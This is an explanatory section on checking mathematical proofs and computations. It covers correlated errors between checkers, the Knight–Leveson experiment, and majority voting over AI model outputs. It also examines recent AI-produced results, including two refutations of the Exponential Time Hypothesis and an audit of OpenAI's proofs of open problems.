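Every error rate in this section depends on experts' judgement of which proofs were right. Experts can also notice problems that a checker looking for invalid steps may miss. One solution to Guth's problem proved a weaker theorem that followed from standard facts. Several solutions to another problem closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz without proper credit, and Schwartz was evidently one of the referees.

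Human reviewers can also explain a result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it.

Referees are not especially reliable at confirming that a long proof is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that this is the job referees are least able to guarantee, although the public believes it is their main one. A referee may spend most of the available time judging whether the result is new, important and well explained. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found mistakes in papers already published in top mathematical journals, which led the authors to revise their papers.

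We don't know how often expert referees wrongly accept a proof. Measuring this would require a more reliable way to judge the same proofs. Lean could provide one for some of them, but the proofs that are easiest to formalise may also be the easiest to referee.

Expert review is more clearly limited by speed. First Proof needed 30 experts and a two-day meeting to judge 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages. At that pace, 722 manuscripts of the same length would take more than 18 such meetings. Liu estimates that OSVerify checks a paper in one to five hours, and many copies can run at once.

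Wrong proofs take up referees' time too, and whoever submits them usually doesn't pay for that time. First Proof changed its scoring in the third round to account for this. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. One system, Siege, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems. Each submission was assigned at least two referees, so this saved them from writing at least ten reports.

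## Independent re-derivation

A referee who follows a proof step by step may miss the same gap its author missed. In a re-derivation, the checker starts again from the problem and reaches the conclusion by a separate route, without relying on the first answer.

For example, checking the Hadamard matrix of order 668 meant comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. One way to get this figure is to multiply 668 by 667 and halve the result, because the multiplication counts each pair twice. Someone who forgets to halve gets 445,556, and may well get it again on a second try. Another way is to pair the first row with the 667 below it, the second with the 666 below it, and so on, then add the numbers from 667 down to 1. This method has no halving step to forget, so if it also gives 222,778, the first calculation did not contain that mistake.

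Suppose two people each get a figure right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 values, the two give the same wrong answer only 0.04% of the time. When their figures match, the chance that they are correct is 64/64.04, or 99.9%. But if everyone who gets it wrong makes the same mistake, such as forgetting to halve the result, all wrong answers match, and the chance falls to 64/68, or 94%.

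### How much a second check adds

Two checkers accepting a proof is weaker evidence than two matching numerical answers, because all checkers who miss an error give the same verdict. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of errors. If the checks are independent, the second misses 20% of the errors that the first missed, so together they miss 4% of all errors.

The general formula takes a few steps to derive. For each error, let *X* be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 if it catches it, and let *Y* be the same for the second check. Let *q* be the share of errors that each check misses. The product *XY* is 1 only when both checks miss the error, so its average is the share that both miss. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is this share minus *q*², the share expected if the checks were independent. The variance of each is *q* − *q*², or *q*(1 − *q*). The correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided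 by this variance, so:

share missed by both = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. For 100 errors, the possibilities look like this:

| Correlation | First check misses | Second check catches, of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If half of submitted proofs are correct, and a check accepts every correct proof and 20% of incorrect ones, a proof that passes is correct 83% of the time. Passing a second check with the same error rate raises this to 96% if the two checks' errors on incorrect proofs are independent, and to 89% if those errors have a correlation of 0.5.

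The correlation between two checks doesn't determine how well ten would do. Suppose one error in nine is undetectable by any check, and each check independently misses 10% of the rest. One check then misses 20% of errors and two both miss 12%, but ten still miss 11%, so adding more checks of the same kind after the second is almost useless. Now suppose that a third of errors are hard to detect, that each check independently misses 60% of these, and that every check catches all the others. One check and two checks miss the same shares as in the first case, but ten miss only 0.2%.

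### What has to be separate

Two derivations can share an error if they depend on the same thing. Two delivery planners who use the same table of travel times will both be wrong if it includes a road that has closed. Two programs written by different teams can both fail if they call the same faulty library, and two proofs can both fail if they cite the same false lemma. A person who writes two programs from the same instructions may misread them the same way both times. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. Someone who sees the first answer before deriving the second may also stop looking for mistakes once the two match.

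Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether having different people write the code is enough. They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

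Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, roughly ten times as many as we would expect from the programs' individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Two inputs caused eight programs to fail.

Some of the students had separately made the same mistake, for example by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the specification required. Working separately didn't prevent this because all the students faced the same difficult parts of the problem.

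Voting can still help, since many of the failures in the experiment affected only one program. But the experiment may have missed some shared errors. Knight and Leveson checked the answers against those of another program, so a mistake common to all 28 programs would not have counted as a failure.

### Running a model again and asking another one

The simplest way to check an AI model's answer is to run the same model again. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, which samples many solutions from one model and takes the most common final answer. On a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

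Voting corrects errors that vary from run to run, but it can make the final answer less reliable when most runs make the same error. Suppose a model fails to halve the number of pairs in 60% of its runs and gets the right answer in the other 40%. A majority vote among 101 runs is then right only about 2% of the time.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured this limit by sampling up to 10,000 solutions per problem from a small Llama model. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of competition problems with at least one correct solution rose from 83% to 98%. But the best method for picking an answer, whether by voting or by another model's scores, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy, since correct solutions were often too rare to be picked. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it can't directly choose among prose proofs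 that all reach the same conclusion.

Asking a different model helps more, but models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies.

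Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, but the trend gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

Using a model from another family still has some value. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the 2025 paper on checkers' precision, found that models gained more from having a different family check their answers than from checking their own. However, twelve rounds of review using models from two companies missed the error in the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

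A different argument can help even if it comes from the same model, because it changes which steps could be wrong. For example, a user could ask the model to prove a theorem again without the first proof's central lemma. If the second proof is valid, the theorem holds even if there is an error in that lemma. Two models that give the same argument in different words provide little protection against a flaw in it.

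### Two refutations of one hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set *n* yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition, such as "Ana works, Ben works, or Carl doesn't", involves at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

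Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both companies' algorithms. It is 2 to a power proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false.

The timing suggests that neither proof was based on the other. The references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) date OpenAI's paper to 17 October, with a revision on 25 October, and Anthropic's to 26 October, the day both companies announced their results. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm on 16 October.

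The methods differ too. Anthropic's algorithm turns the conditions into a network of tables that share strings of bits. It rewrites the requirement that the shared strings match as a sum of simpler terms, merges groups of tables, and repeats. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) proves a limit on how fast a broad class of such algorithms can be, and notes that OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class.

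This separation is valuable because nobody can test either algorithm by running it. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the announced running time tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). No computer could store a larger input. For Anthropic's algorithm, Majdoddin and another researcher separately calculated how large an input must be for the proven running time to be an improvement. Both got 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses for one type of formula. Their agreement on such a specific figure is strong evidence that they did the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't test the procedure, because both took that from Anthropic's paper.

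Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper describes its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Such a review is close to running the same model again. This doesn't weaken the kernel's check of the Lean proof, but AI models also compared that proof with the printed one, and they could all miss the same mismatch between the two.

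Other researchers soon found simpler proofs. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one, though neither achieved the best running time. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that in November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively, though they say the main ideas were their own.

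These researchers already knew the hypothesis was false and could study the original proofs, so their work is less independent than the two companies' refutations. But a short, self-contained proof doesn't depend on every step of the originals being right and is easier for others to check. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to study its proof.

### When the conclusions only partly match

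In August 2026, OpenAI released AI-produced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine 18 reports on individual results and compare them with later research. They organised the project that produced the reports and wrote some of the reviews, so they are largely assessing their own project. They disclose this and warn that the 18 reports did not come from 18 independent reviewers.

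The audit distinguishes between the theorem proved in Lean, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement the company announced. Later work may support one without supporting the others.

One of the ten results refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build from a group a system of operators called a von Neumann algebra. Different groups can produce the same algebra, but Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens within a certain class of groups. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of different groups in this class that all have the same algebra.

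The mathematician Zhou separately constructed two different groups in the class that have the same algebra. One such pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so the conjecture would still be false even if OpenAI's proof contained an error. But Zhou's pair doesn't support the claim that there is an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki describe Zhou's work as independent of OpenAI's project and done at the same time, but Zhou used GPT-5.6 Sol, so both results involved OpenAI models.

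The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart received similar support. Liu writes that days after OpenAI published its disproof in May, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker one. The second disproof supports the conclusion that the conjecture is false, but not the full strength of OpenAI's result.

A later result can also be stronger than the original and imply it. Another of the ten results concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in *n* dimensions. The task is to find a grid point whose distance from a given target is within some factor of the shortest possible. OpenAI proved that this is hard even for a factor of *n*¹ᐟ⁴⁰⁰, and a researcher named Song later proved it for factors just below *n*¹ᐟ⁸. In 100 million dimensions, these factors are about 1.05 and just under 10. Song's result implies OpenAI's because any method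 that always gets within the smaller factor also gets within the larger one.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider Song's proof the most direct support that any of the later papers gives to one of the ten theorems, provided its definitions and assumptions match OpenAI's. The support would be much weaker if the proof relied on OpenAI's theorem, because an error in the theorem would then affect Song's proof too.

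Other papers build on the ten results in ways that are harder to count as checks. One of OpenAI's proofs constructed a non-sofic group, which is roughly a group that finite systems can't approximate well. A follow-up paper found different examples with the same technical criterion. This is good evidence that the method works on other examples, but an error in the criterion would undermine both papers. Another follow-up determined exactly when an inequality proved by OpenAI becomes an equality, which is a separate question and doesn't confirm the inequality.

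For the Navier–Stokes equations, it is less clear how separate the efforts were. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced its proof in September, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. OpenAI said it had not accessed the two men's specific user data, but they had used its products, and it could not rule out that anonymised data from this use had helped improve its models.

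Two similar proofs would be less useful as checks on each other if one borrowed an idea from the other, though borrowing doesn't make a Lean-checked proof less correct. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that a fluid's motion can break down without any outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that its numerical part had not yet been released. Their theorem implies that breakdown is possible when a force is allowed, because the force can be zero. But it doesn't imply OpenAI's whole theorem, because there the fluid starts at rest, and a fluid at rest never moves without a force.

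### Objections need checking too

The reviewers in the Sienicki project at first thought they had found an error in one of the ten proofs. The proof involves a game that two players repeat many times, and one step requires their average chance of losing the remaining rounds to exceed a certain threshold. A bar over the symbol for winning makes it mean losing, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning.

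The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may have had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. If ten people or AI models had checked the same extracted text, they might all have raised the same objection, and their agreement would have seemed convincing. Looking at the original page gave better evidence because it didn't depend on the extraction software.

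Sienicki and Sienicki report that no confirmed error remains in any of the ten main results after the reviews. They distinguish a confirmed error, such as a false statement or a counterexample, from three weaker findings: the proof leaves a necessary step unjustified, the proof omits a routine calculation that a reader can restore, or the reviewer did not check deeply enough to reach a verdict.

One reviewer of OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a geometry problem, asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as incompletely verified rather than averaging the two recommendations into a single score.

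Some reviews re-derived only part of a result. One review covered a theorem about the limits of a standard method for bounding how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. The reviewer independently recalculated the main constant, ½ log₂(2π/*e*), and also got about 0.6044. An error in that part of the calculation is therefore unlikely, but the reviewer did not claim to have checked every estimate in the proof.

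### When two solvers agree on a plan

Suppose a company runs the same delivery problem through two solvers, and both give 4,000 euros as the lowest possible cost. If the solvers don't share code, separate bugs are unlikely to have produced the same wrong figure. The agreement is therefore evidence that the computation is correct, even if the routes differ, because several plans can have the same cost.

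Agreement between the two solvers doesn't reveal a rule missing from the input file, such as the customers' closing times. Both solvers, and any third one added as a check, would correctly solve the same wrong problem and find the same cost.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if neither solver has proved a bound, since two search programs that leave the same plans unsearched can both miss a better one.

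Disagreement between solvers can be more informative than agreement. If one solver reports that no plan costs less than 4,000 euros and another finds a feasible plan for 3,950, the first solver's bound is wrong.

Combining the results of two unfinished runs can also give a smaller proven gap. Suppose one solver has a plan costing 4,020 euros and a lower bound of 3,950, while the other has a plan costing 4,000 and a lower bound of 3,900. Their proven gaps are 1.8% and 2.6%. The cheaper plan and the higher bound together give a gap of 50/3,950, or 1.3%. This is valid only if both solvers use the same rules and costs.

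To check the formulation, the company can ask a second person or AI model to write one from the original instructions without seeing the first. The company then solves both for several days. If the costs differ, at least one formulation or computation is wrong. The costs can match even when a formulation is missing a rule, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, so the company should also test each formulation's best plan against the other's rules. If a plan breaks one of those rules, the company can decide whether the rule is real.

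This test fails if both writers worked from instructions that never mentioned closing times. The company then needs other information, such as records of failed deliveries or a report from a driver who found a shop closed.
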